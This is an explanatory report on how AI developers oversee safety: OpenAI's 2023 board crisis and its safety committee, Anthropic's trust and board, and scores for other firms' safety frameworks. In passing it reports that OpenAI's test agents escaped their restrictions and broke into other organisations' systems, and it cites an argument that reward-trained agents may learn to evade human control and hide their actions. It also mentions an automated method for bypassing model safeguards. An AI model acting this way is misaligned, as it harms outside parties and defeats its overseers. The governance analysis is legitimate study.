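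These cases are well known, and ordinary committees leave less of a record, whether they did well or badly. It is also hard to compare trials with and without a committee, because dangerous trials are more likely to have one. The argument for committees rests mostly on how they work, supported by examples in which they clearly stopped something harmful.

### What a company board lacks

A trial's monitoring committee essentially has to answer only whether the trial should continue as planned. Boeing's directors had to consider profits, rivals, strikes, dividends and the chief executive's pay as well as safety. A board with that many concerns can easily neglect safety. A safety committee helps, but its members still sit on the full board and are jointly responsible for the share price.

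The committee and the sponsor also agree beforehand what counts as harm and how much evidence of it is enough to stop the trial. Few companies do this. If a board hasn't agreed how many failed inspections would justify stopping a production line, it has to make that decision when a stoppage is already expensive and managers are arguing that the month's failures were unusual.

Direct access to the data would be harder for an aircraft maker to copy. A trial assigns patients to groups at random and records the same outcomes for all of them. An aircraft maker has no control group, and its worst outcomes happen too rarely for a count to be useful. Its overseers would have to track more common problems that precede them.

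To catch missing records like Boeing's, an auditor who reported directly to the safety committee could check 200 parts removals a month against the paperwork. If workers failed to record 2 per cent of removals, the auditor would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one case in the first month. The committee could decide in advance that, say, five cases in a month would halt deliveries until managers found the cause. Workers might fill in the forms without doing the work, so the auditor would also need to open some panels and count the bolts.

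## How did OpenAI build its safety oversight?

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most things people can) benefits all of humanity. Its directors could remove the chief executive long before any of them was assigned to decide whether a new model was safe to release. They removed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days. OpenAI built most of its present safety oversight after that.

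### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

At the start of that month the board had six members. Three ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so four votes were enough for a majority.

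Sutskever knew by far the most about the technology of any director, and he co-led OpenAI's research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Toner was an expert on the risks of AI but not a machine-learning researcher. Sutskever was therefore the director best able to judge technical claims, but he worked for Sam Altman, the chief executive whose claims the board had to assess.

The board had a lot of formal power. It controlled the non-profit, which controlled the business, and TIME notes that its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this structure, which was supposed to protect safety decisions from commercial pressure.

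The board had much less control over what it heard. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so its managers may not have thought the launch was a matter for the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* also quotes her accusing Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright. She said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the board could not do its job without information it could trust.

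Some of what the directors learned came from Sutskever. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2023 he sent secret memos about Altman and Brockman to three other directors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the article in *OpenAI #16*, Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages and sent them in a form that would disappear, because he was afraid of Altman. This gave the board information that did not go through the chief executive, but it depended on one executive being willing to risk his career.

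On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence. All but Toner had joined the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019. This fits the finding by Coles and colleagues that directors who joined before the chief executive are more willing to dismiss him, though a single case is weak evidence.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

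Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares in the company. Nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The board still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but using it might have left the laboratory with hardly any researchers.

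Altman has described the problem similarly. According to California Insider, he said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own.

OpenAI's experience adds a condition to the earlier worked example, which is that the board's decisions have to hold. If only one in five of the independent experts' decisions survived the reaction of staff and investors, the experts would stop about 8 per cent of bad decisions instead of 38 per cent. A board's decision is probably much more likely to hold when it asks for something smaller. Hundreds of employees might resign over the loss of a popular chief executive, but they are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay to a model's release.

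Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury Secretary, joined as a director. Fortune (2023) remarked that Summers might not share Altman's technical knowledge. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board with three new directors, whose backgrounds were in medicine and philanthropy, law, and consumer technology. None of the newcomers was an AI researcher. The new board therefore knew more about running large organisations and less about AI safety than the failed board it replaced.

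### Two accounts of the dismissal

OpenAI disputes that the 2023 board acted to protect safety. Taylor replied to Toner's podcast interview by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale for a committee of the new board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes him as saying the review found that the decision to remove Altman "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", nor on the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. In its summary of the review, OpenAI said that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

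These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner's main complaint is that the board couldn't rely on what Altman told it, which would be a reason to dismiss him even if every product was safe. The disagreement is over whether his conduct was bad enough to justify dismissing him. Outsiders can't settle that because OpenAI never published WilmerHale's report.

A 2026 trial also left open whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman three years earlier, because the court only had to rule on Elon Musk's case. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. Altman faced questions in court about board members' claims that he had kept effective control of the non-profit's board and hindered its work. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*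 reported.

Toner told The Verge in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She said the directors had known it would be painful. She also argued that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, and that more people with different perspectives should share the decisions. That argument would apply to OpenAI even if Altman had told the board everything.

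### A safety committee with the chief executive on it

On 28 May 2024 the board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the research on controlling future AI, had left the company that month. TIME quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had just begun to train its next major model, so the committee was too late to influence that model's earliest design choices but early enough to influence its testing and release.

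Taylor chaired the committee. According to OpenAI (2024), the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five employees joined them: the heads of preparedness (which assesses the most serious risks), safety systems, alignment science and security, and the new chief scientist. OpenAI also planned to consult outside specialists, including two former government officials with cybersecurity experience.

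Six of the committee's nine members worked for OpenAI, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee had plenty of technical knowledge, but almost all of it belonged to people Altman could dismiss. It also had little power. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June and brought security expertise.

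Zico Kolter, who joined the board and the SSC on 8 August 2024, was the first AI researcher among the committee's outside directors. He headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI credited him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning that certain small changes to the input provably cannot change the answer. In 2023, his team also found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of large language models. That experience should help him know what to ask when a company says its safeguards work.

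Kolter also worked in industry, as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to the AI security start-up Gray Swan, and these jobs bear on his independence. The Bradford Era (2024) observed that he was the only AI researcher on OpenAI's board, and that his appointment should help answer criticism that the SSC was made up of insiders. He brought technical safety knowledge, but his published biography mentioned no experience of governing a regulated hazard.

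In September the board made larger changes to the committee. Altman left it after less than four months, Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Kolter had been an expert member for only about five weeks, while the committee was still advisory, before he became its chair.

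### How has the committee used its power?

OpenAI tests each major model against thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask for further safeguards or stop the release even if the model passes. This power matters because the thresholds cover only the dangers OpenAI foresaw when it wrote them.

For more than a year, the public did not know whether the committee had ever requested a delay to a model release. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he would not say whether it had, because its proceedings were confidential.

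When he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026, he said the SSC had formally requested a delay twice. He said its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by campaigners and lawyers who had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony as evidence that the committee has real power.

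Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence about the SSC, but it omits which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Two formal requests might mean that OpenAI usually brings the committee well-tested models, or that the committee seldom objects. The lack of resistance from managers might mean that they respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that caused them little disruption.

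The SSC has more authority than a clinical trial's data monitoring committee but less independent information, because OpenAI's own staff run most of the tests it reviews. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff.

### What the attorneys general secured

In 2024 OpenAI planned a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. Its first proposal would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. After a year of review and negotiation, they agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised version.

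The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. It kept a stake of about 26 per cent, which was then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). More importantly for oversight, it kept a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors.

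The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms that concern safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
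- It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- The Foundation must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority.

Under the mission rule, OpenAI's directors are supposed to count the harm to everybody, unlike the board in the earlier example of the half-built plant. But the rule applies only to safety and security questions, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides which questions those are. For example, bringing a launch forward by a month could be a commercial matter, or a safety matter if it shortens the testing.

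Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their main effect may be to make those powers harder to take away. In 2023 no outside authority had a formal role in protecting the board from investors and staff. Now the Foundation would have to notify a state official before a chief executive could weaken the SSC, although the official would have no automatic veto.

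### Why Kolter has no vote on the company's board

Under the agreement, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He gets all the information that its directors regularly receive, and anything else about safety that the company shares with them. But he isn't a director, so he can't vote.

The agreement doesn't explain why it keeps Kolter off the company's board, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) strongly suggests a reason. One of the attorney general's aims was to prevent the company's financial interests from diluting its safety mission. A director of the company has to approve budgets, sales targets and share issues, and owes duties to its investors when doing so. If Kolter voted on a launch that the company needed for its next fundraising, he would find it harder to judge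 that launch's safety. Keeping him off the board avoids this conflict, and he loses little because his committee holds the power to halt a release.

The arrangement also gave the Foundation one director who did not sit on the company's board, as all its other directors did. The Foundation could remove the company's directors for neglecting safety, but almost everyone voting would have been one of those directors. The attorneys general therefore required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

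Kolter is entitled to whatever the company tells its board. But if managers don't tell the board about a failed test, he has no automatic right to hear about it, so his committee has to know enough to ask. Boeing's directors faced a similar problem.

One critic, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice and that the commitments could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously. He was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Calvin later co-wrote the Not For Private Gain review, which found no sign that the committee had any staff.

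### Two bankers and an alignment researcher

OpenAI next appointed two finance experts in July 2026, David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of BNY Mellon. Asianet Newsable reported that Vince would chair the audit committee as OpenAI prepared for a possible stock market listing. Both men joined both boards, so neither filled the vacancy for a director who served only the Foundation. Their appointments made sense for a company preparing to face public investors, but added nothing to its technical knowledge of safety.

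That summer, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their restrictions and broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI (2026) said the SSC was overseeing its review of the most serious incident. The company has not said publicly whether the committee knew about any earlier warning signs. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the second week of September, according to a Ukrainian article by Dmytro Syzov (2026) that draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

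On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and served for a time as a trustee of the body that elects directors at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Since 2024 he had worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He therefore came closer than Kolter to combining technical safety knowledge with experience of public oversight, though the government body he worked for has no regulatory power to stop a launch.

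Christiano kept his government post, but the OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### Christiano's reasons for joining

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he thinks there is a meaningful risk that people will permanently lose control of AI very soon. He also thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

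Christiano's argument begins with AI that can do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might fully automate this research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. After that, each improvement would provide more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. If this feedback is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so. Much of his case for urgency depends on the feedback being that strong, and he admits that the evidence for this is very uncertain.

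The rest of the argument is that training agents to earn as much reward as they can might teach them to get it by evading human control and hiding what they did. Christiano sees the recent incidents as evidence that this danger is no longer just theoretical. A sudden increase in ability would make such agents harder to correct and much more dangerous.

He puts the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, while warning that these are only rough statements of belief. Together they imply that the danger grows. If the first year passes safely, the chance of disaster over the following two is

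1 − (0.85 ÷ 0.96) = 11 per cent

or nearly 6 per cent a year. On these figures, an overseer appointed in 2026 would arrive before most of the danger he is worried about, but with very little time to spare.

Christiano said his decision neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

The summer's incidents may have led to Christiano's appointment, but the Foundation's announcement doesn't say so. The Foundation had another reason to act, because the deadline for a second director who served only the Foundation was about seven weeks away. Christiano might not meet that requirement under California's agreement, which refers to "at least one current" director. He would not count if that means somebody who was already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version has no such wording.

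### Would an earlier expert have made a difference?

The next table shows when OpenAI's board included people who had worked on AI safety, and which directors could hold back a model.

| Period | Directors who had worked on AI safety | Who could delay a release |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal in November 2023 | Sutskever (technical research), Toner (policy) | Full board |
| November 2023 to August 2024 | None | Full board, with advice from the SSC from May |
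| August to September 2024 | Kolter | Full board, with advice from the SSC |
| September 2024 to September 2026 | Kolter | SSC |
| From 9 September 2026 | Kolter, Christiano | SSC |

The clearest gap lasted from the change of board in November 2023 until Kolter joined almost nine months later. No public record shows what an expert would have changed during that time. An expert might have asked for longer tests of a particular model, or might have achieved very little on a board that was busy rebuilding the company.

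The periods before and after the gap suggest that expertise was not enough. The 2023 board had expertise, but could not get reliable information or keep its main decision in force. Kolter had chaired the SSC for well over a year and a half before the incidents of 2026. The incidents do not show that he failed, because there might have been more without him.

OpenAI's next big delay came on 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano joined, when it postponed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the postponement to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, and does not mention the SSC. Christiano may have influenced the decision, but nothing public shows that he did. In an interview carried in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models,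 citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called it a good decision but doubted that companies can be trusted to weigh such risks properly when a competitor is close behind.

OpenAI could resolve some of this uncertainty without revealing technical secrets. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish when and how the SSC used its powers, and how the company kept the committee informed as problems emerged. Until OpenAI publishes this, outsiders can't tell whether the committee overlooked a warning or never received one.

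## Who oversees safety at Anthropic and other AI developers?

Paul Christiano helped oversee Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, before he joined OpenAI's safety committee. In 2023 he became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic's board also has a safety committee, though its powers are less clear than those of OpenAI's committee and its members have different expertise.

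### A trust planned from the start

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that legal permission to weigh the public interest against profit was not enough. In an ordinary company only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the trust is based on a special class of shares. These Class T shares pay no profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

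Anthropic's founders put an early version of the trust into their investment documents in 2021, although it was not due to elect any directors until 2023. Its power then grew in stages that depended on the date and on how much money the company had raised. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The company phased in this power because it thought that a young company often works best with few people involved in its decisions, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. It also wanted time to correct an untested design.

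This resembles the case for waiting to appoint independent directors to a start-up, except that Anthropic's founders committed to a timetable. Making a promise before the company succeeds also leaves its chief executive less to bargain over later, provided he can't easily undo the promise.

A press report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the trust would elect three of five directors by November 2024. But after Reed Hastings joined in May 2025, the trust's appointees held only two of the five seats. Chris Liddell's arrival in February 2026 gave them three of six, and Vas Narasimhan's appointment, which Kingston dates to 14 April 2026, gave them a majority of four of seven. That met the four-year promise but came 17 months later than the report had suggested.

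By then Anthropic was building models it considered too dangerous to release freely. In the month of Narasimhan's appointment, it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. Anthropic had planned its independent majority very early, but got one only when the danger was already serious.

### Trustees and directors

The table lists the trustees and the directors they have appointed.

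| Person | Role | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the trust | 2023 | Global health |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | 2025 | National security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee | January 2026 | Law and government |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | By September 2026 | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | October 2026 | Experimental physics |
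| Jay Kreps | Director | 2024 | Software; led the data company Confluent |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | May 2025 | Led Netflix for 25 years |
| Chris Liddell | Director, safety and risk committee | February 2026 | Finance and government |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director, safety and risk committee | April 2026 | Medicine; chief executive of Novartis |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus for its stock market listing, puts AI safety first among the subjects its trustees should know. Christiano had that knowledge, but none of the present trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety. Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, comes closest on policy because he helped lead a California working group on the most advanced AI models (Anthropic, 2026). Stubbs belonged to a team that helped discover that the universe's expansion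 is accelerating, according to CNA. He can presumably follow a technical argument, but he is known for work in a very different field.

Bernanke has experience regulating a risky industry. He ran the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, before and during the 2008 crisis.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That might not matter if the trustees used their votes to put AI safety experts on the board. So far they have chosen a software entrepreneur, former Netflix head Reed Hastings, a finance executive and a doctor who runs a drug company. When Hastings joined, Shah praised his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society (Los Angeles Times, *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic*, 2025). The director who knows most about AI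 is probably Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the others have to oversee. OpenAI's board had a similar problem in 2023, when its leading technical expert worked for Sam Altman.

The trust makes the outside directors less dependent on the chief executive, because the trustees chose them. All four still count as co-opted under Coles and colleagues' measure, since they joined after Amodei took office.

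Management still has some influence over the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". Kevin Frazier, who works on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

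### What the founders kept

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and the founders arranged to keep control of most shareholder votes. Founder LLC, a company they own together, holds a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can decide how to vote the share. Their control starts to lapse only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

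Two of those three seats belong to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board, so Anthropic has a separate chair and chief executive, but the chair is not independent. She controls the agenda and the board papers while running the company with the chief executive, whom the board most needs to question. As lead independent director, Hastings can partly make up for this if he meets the other outside directors without the Amodeis and insists on seeing safety reports before board meetings.

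Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle board nominations. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the independent trust elects most of its board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trustees still elect their four directors, so the damage may be small, but an executive now has a formal role in board nominations.

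The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Its four directors would have to vote together against the other three. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, adds that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval, so the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven board seats. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei, he could remain a director, because the founders' share controls the vote for his seat.

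The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. From the beginning, large enough majorities of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic described as a failsafe for an experiment. Employees are now due to receive Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Class E shares carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can override the trustees. In a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, staff who sided with a popular founder could therefore use their votes as well as threaten to leave.

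Outside investors would find it very difficult to defend the trust in court. Under the agreement that Sharma describes, an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing to enforce its terms, and must keep them throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, a tenth of the company would be worth $150 billion, though the required stake would cost somewhat less because some shares have no vote. The trustees, the company and Founder LLC have their own rights to enforce the agreement. OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general give its safety committee additional protection.

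The trust protects Anthropic's mission better against outside investors than against its founders. That is useful if the founders are more cautious than the market, as they say they are, but much less useful if the founders themselves are making the mistake.

### A safety committee with two members

Narasimhan and Liddell are the members of the board's safety and risk committee. The committee can't have had its present membership before April 2026, when Narasimhan became a director. By then, an outside expert had chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for more than a year and a half.

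Sharma, citing the prospectus, reports that the committee helps oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic may then delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate.

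It is unclear whether the board committee can overrule them. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates also decides first whether a model is safe enough, but the SSC has explicit authority to halt the release.

Anthropic's policy makes an exception when the company relies heavily on the argument that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a direct say in a safety decision when the company has a particularly tempting excuse. But somebody has to decide whether the company is relying "heavily" on the argument, and Sharma asks who makes sure that managers obtain the approvals before they go ahead.

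### Two kinds of safety expertise

The two committees have chosen different kinds of experts. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. His company has to persuade regulators that a product is safe before selling it, and he will know how independent experts monitor a clinical trial. But his experience is in running a supervised business rather than supervising one. Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and later a deputy chief of staff in the White House (Anthropic, 2026). He should know how a warning can fail to reach the leaders of a large organisation.

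OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Christiano, and members with experience of large organisations. Anthropic's has no comparable AI researcher.

Suppose staff at either company report that a new model refused 1,990 of 2,000 requests for help making a dangerous virus. Kolter might ask whether the testers had used automatically generated attacks, like those his team discovered in 2023. Narasimhan might ask whether the company had set the pass mark before seeing the results, and whether anyone outside the team had checked the original data. The answer to either question could show that the test was worthless, so a committee needs people who would think to ask each one.

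Anthropic's committee could hire technical advisers, and it would probably need them even if one of its members were an AI researcher. The committee has only two members, one of whom runs a multinational drug company, so it has little time to study test results itself. If either member is ill or has a conflict of interest, a single director has to do the committee's work.

### Could Anthropic afford to stop?

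A board is more likely to delay a model if the company can bear the cost. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out the effect of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. They would estimate which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe customers and how much cash would remain.

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Mowshowitz quotes a report that it owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Equal instalments would come to between $11 billion and $16 billion a quarter. Anthropic has other large commitments, but most of its income would continue while one new model was delayed, so it could almost certainly survive a 90-day delay.

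The pressure to release is therefore more likely to come from competitors and the share price than from a shortage of money. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Anthropic has warned investors that it may give up profits for its mission, which should make a delay easier to defend. It also reports that it chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. But withholding a product that customers are waiting for is harder.

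### What do other developers promise?

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy for dealing with the most serious risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against standards drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

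They used 65 criteria, one of which was whether the board had a committee to oversee risk. A framework that didn't mention a subject scored zero on it, a partial treatment scored 25 per cent, and an excellent one scored 90. The criteria formed four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Some criteria counted for more than others within a group, but each group counted equally in the total. Anthropic's overall score, for example, was

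(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34 per cent

This was the highest of the twelve, just ahead of OpenAI's 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90 per cent on board risk committees. Anthropic scored 25 per cent, because its board received safety reports and approved changes to the policy but had no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10 per cent or less.

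A risk committee isn't enough if directors have no clear assurance that they will hear about the danger. Naver's framework, for example, lets the board or a risk committee make the final decision, but it scored only 10 per cent for how information about risks reaches senior managers and the board. Its overall score was also 10 per cent.

Information can also fail to reach directors at companies with better scores. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an executive. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to a director, which is better than Boeing's arrangement in that respect. Most reports would still depend on a manager to pass them on to the board.

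### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written in their frameworks, rather than what they did. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in its framework to share test results but then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A company can also do more than it has written down, so a low score doesn't show that it has no board risk committee. Microsoft scored no more than 10 per cent for having one, yet it said in 2024 that its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversaw its work on responsible AI.

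OpenAI scored zero on the criterion of having an oversight body outside the board, even though a non-profit controlled the company. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because its policy described the trust's role. The scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 of Abu Dhabi, which came third of the twelve companies, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

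The other large developers' frameworks contain little about what directors do. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, refers to unnamed "corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework. Meta mentions a leadership team. Microsoft gives named responsibilities to senior executives and subjects its framework to internal audit, which none of the others describes as clearly. xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, gives few details of who is responsible for which risks.

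A safety committee at these companies would also have to deal with a powerful founder or a very broad business. SpaceX's recent stock market listing concentrated power in Musk's hands. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise these concerns at Meta's annual meetings. Alphabet's and Microsoft's directors have to oversee advertising, software and cloud computing as well as AI, so an AI risk could get only a few minutes of their attention.

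Chinese developers had published even less at the time of the study. Zhipu AI and MiniMax had promised frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not produced them. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. The four companies' boards may still discuss safety, but outsiders had no framework showing who was responsible for it.

The next table compares the developers. Its scores for a board risk committee come from Stelling and colleagues, but the other columns include later changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

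| Developer | Who oversees safety, as publicly described | Leading people and dates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SSC, which can halt a release | Kolter, chair since September 2024; Christiano, member since September 2026 | 90% |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee; trust elects most directors | Narasimhan and Liddell, 2026 | 25% |
| Naver | Board or its risk committee makes the final decision | Not named in the study | 90% |
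| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Unnamed governance bodies review the framework | Not named in the study | 10% or less |
| Meta | Leadership team | Not named in the study | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | Senior executives; a board committee covers responsible AI | Not named in the study | 10% or less |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Few details in its framework | Not named in the study | 10% or less |
| DeepSeek | No framework at the time of the study | – | Not scored |

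Anthropic has changed the most since the assessment, which used its May 2025 policy. It now has a safety committee and a board majority elected by the trust. The earlier policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous abilities without them. Since the February 2026 version, the board and the trust have had a role in approving arguments for doing so. At OpenAI, the October 2025 agreements strengthened the SSC's position, and Christiano has added to its technical knowledge.

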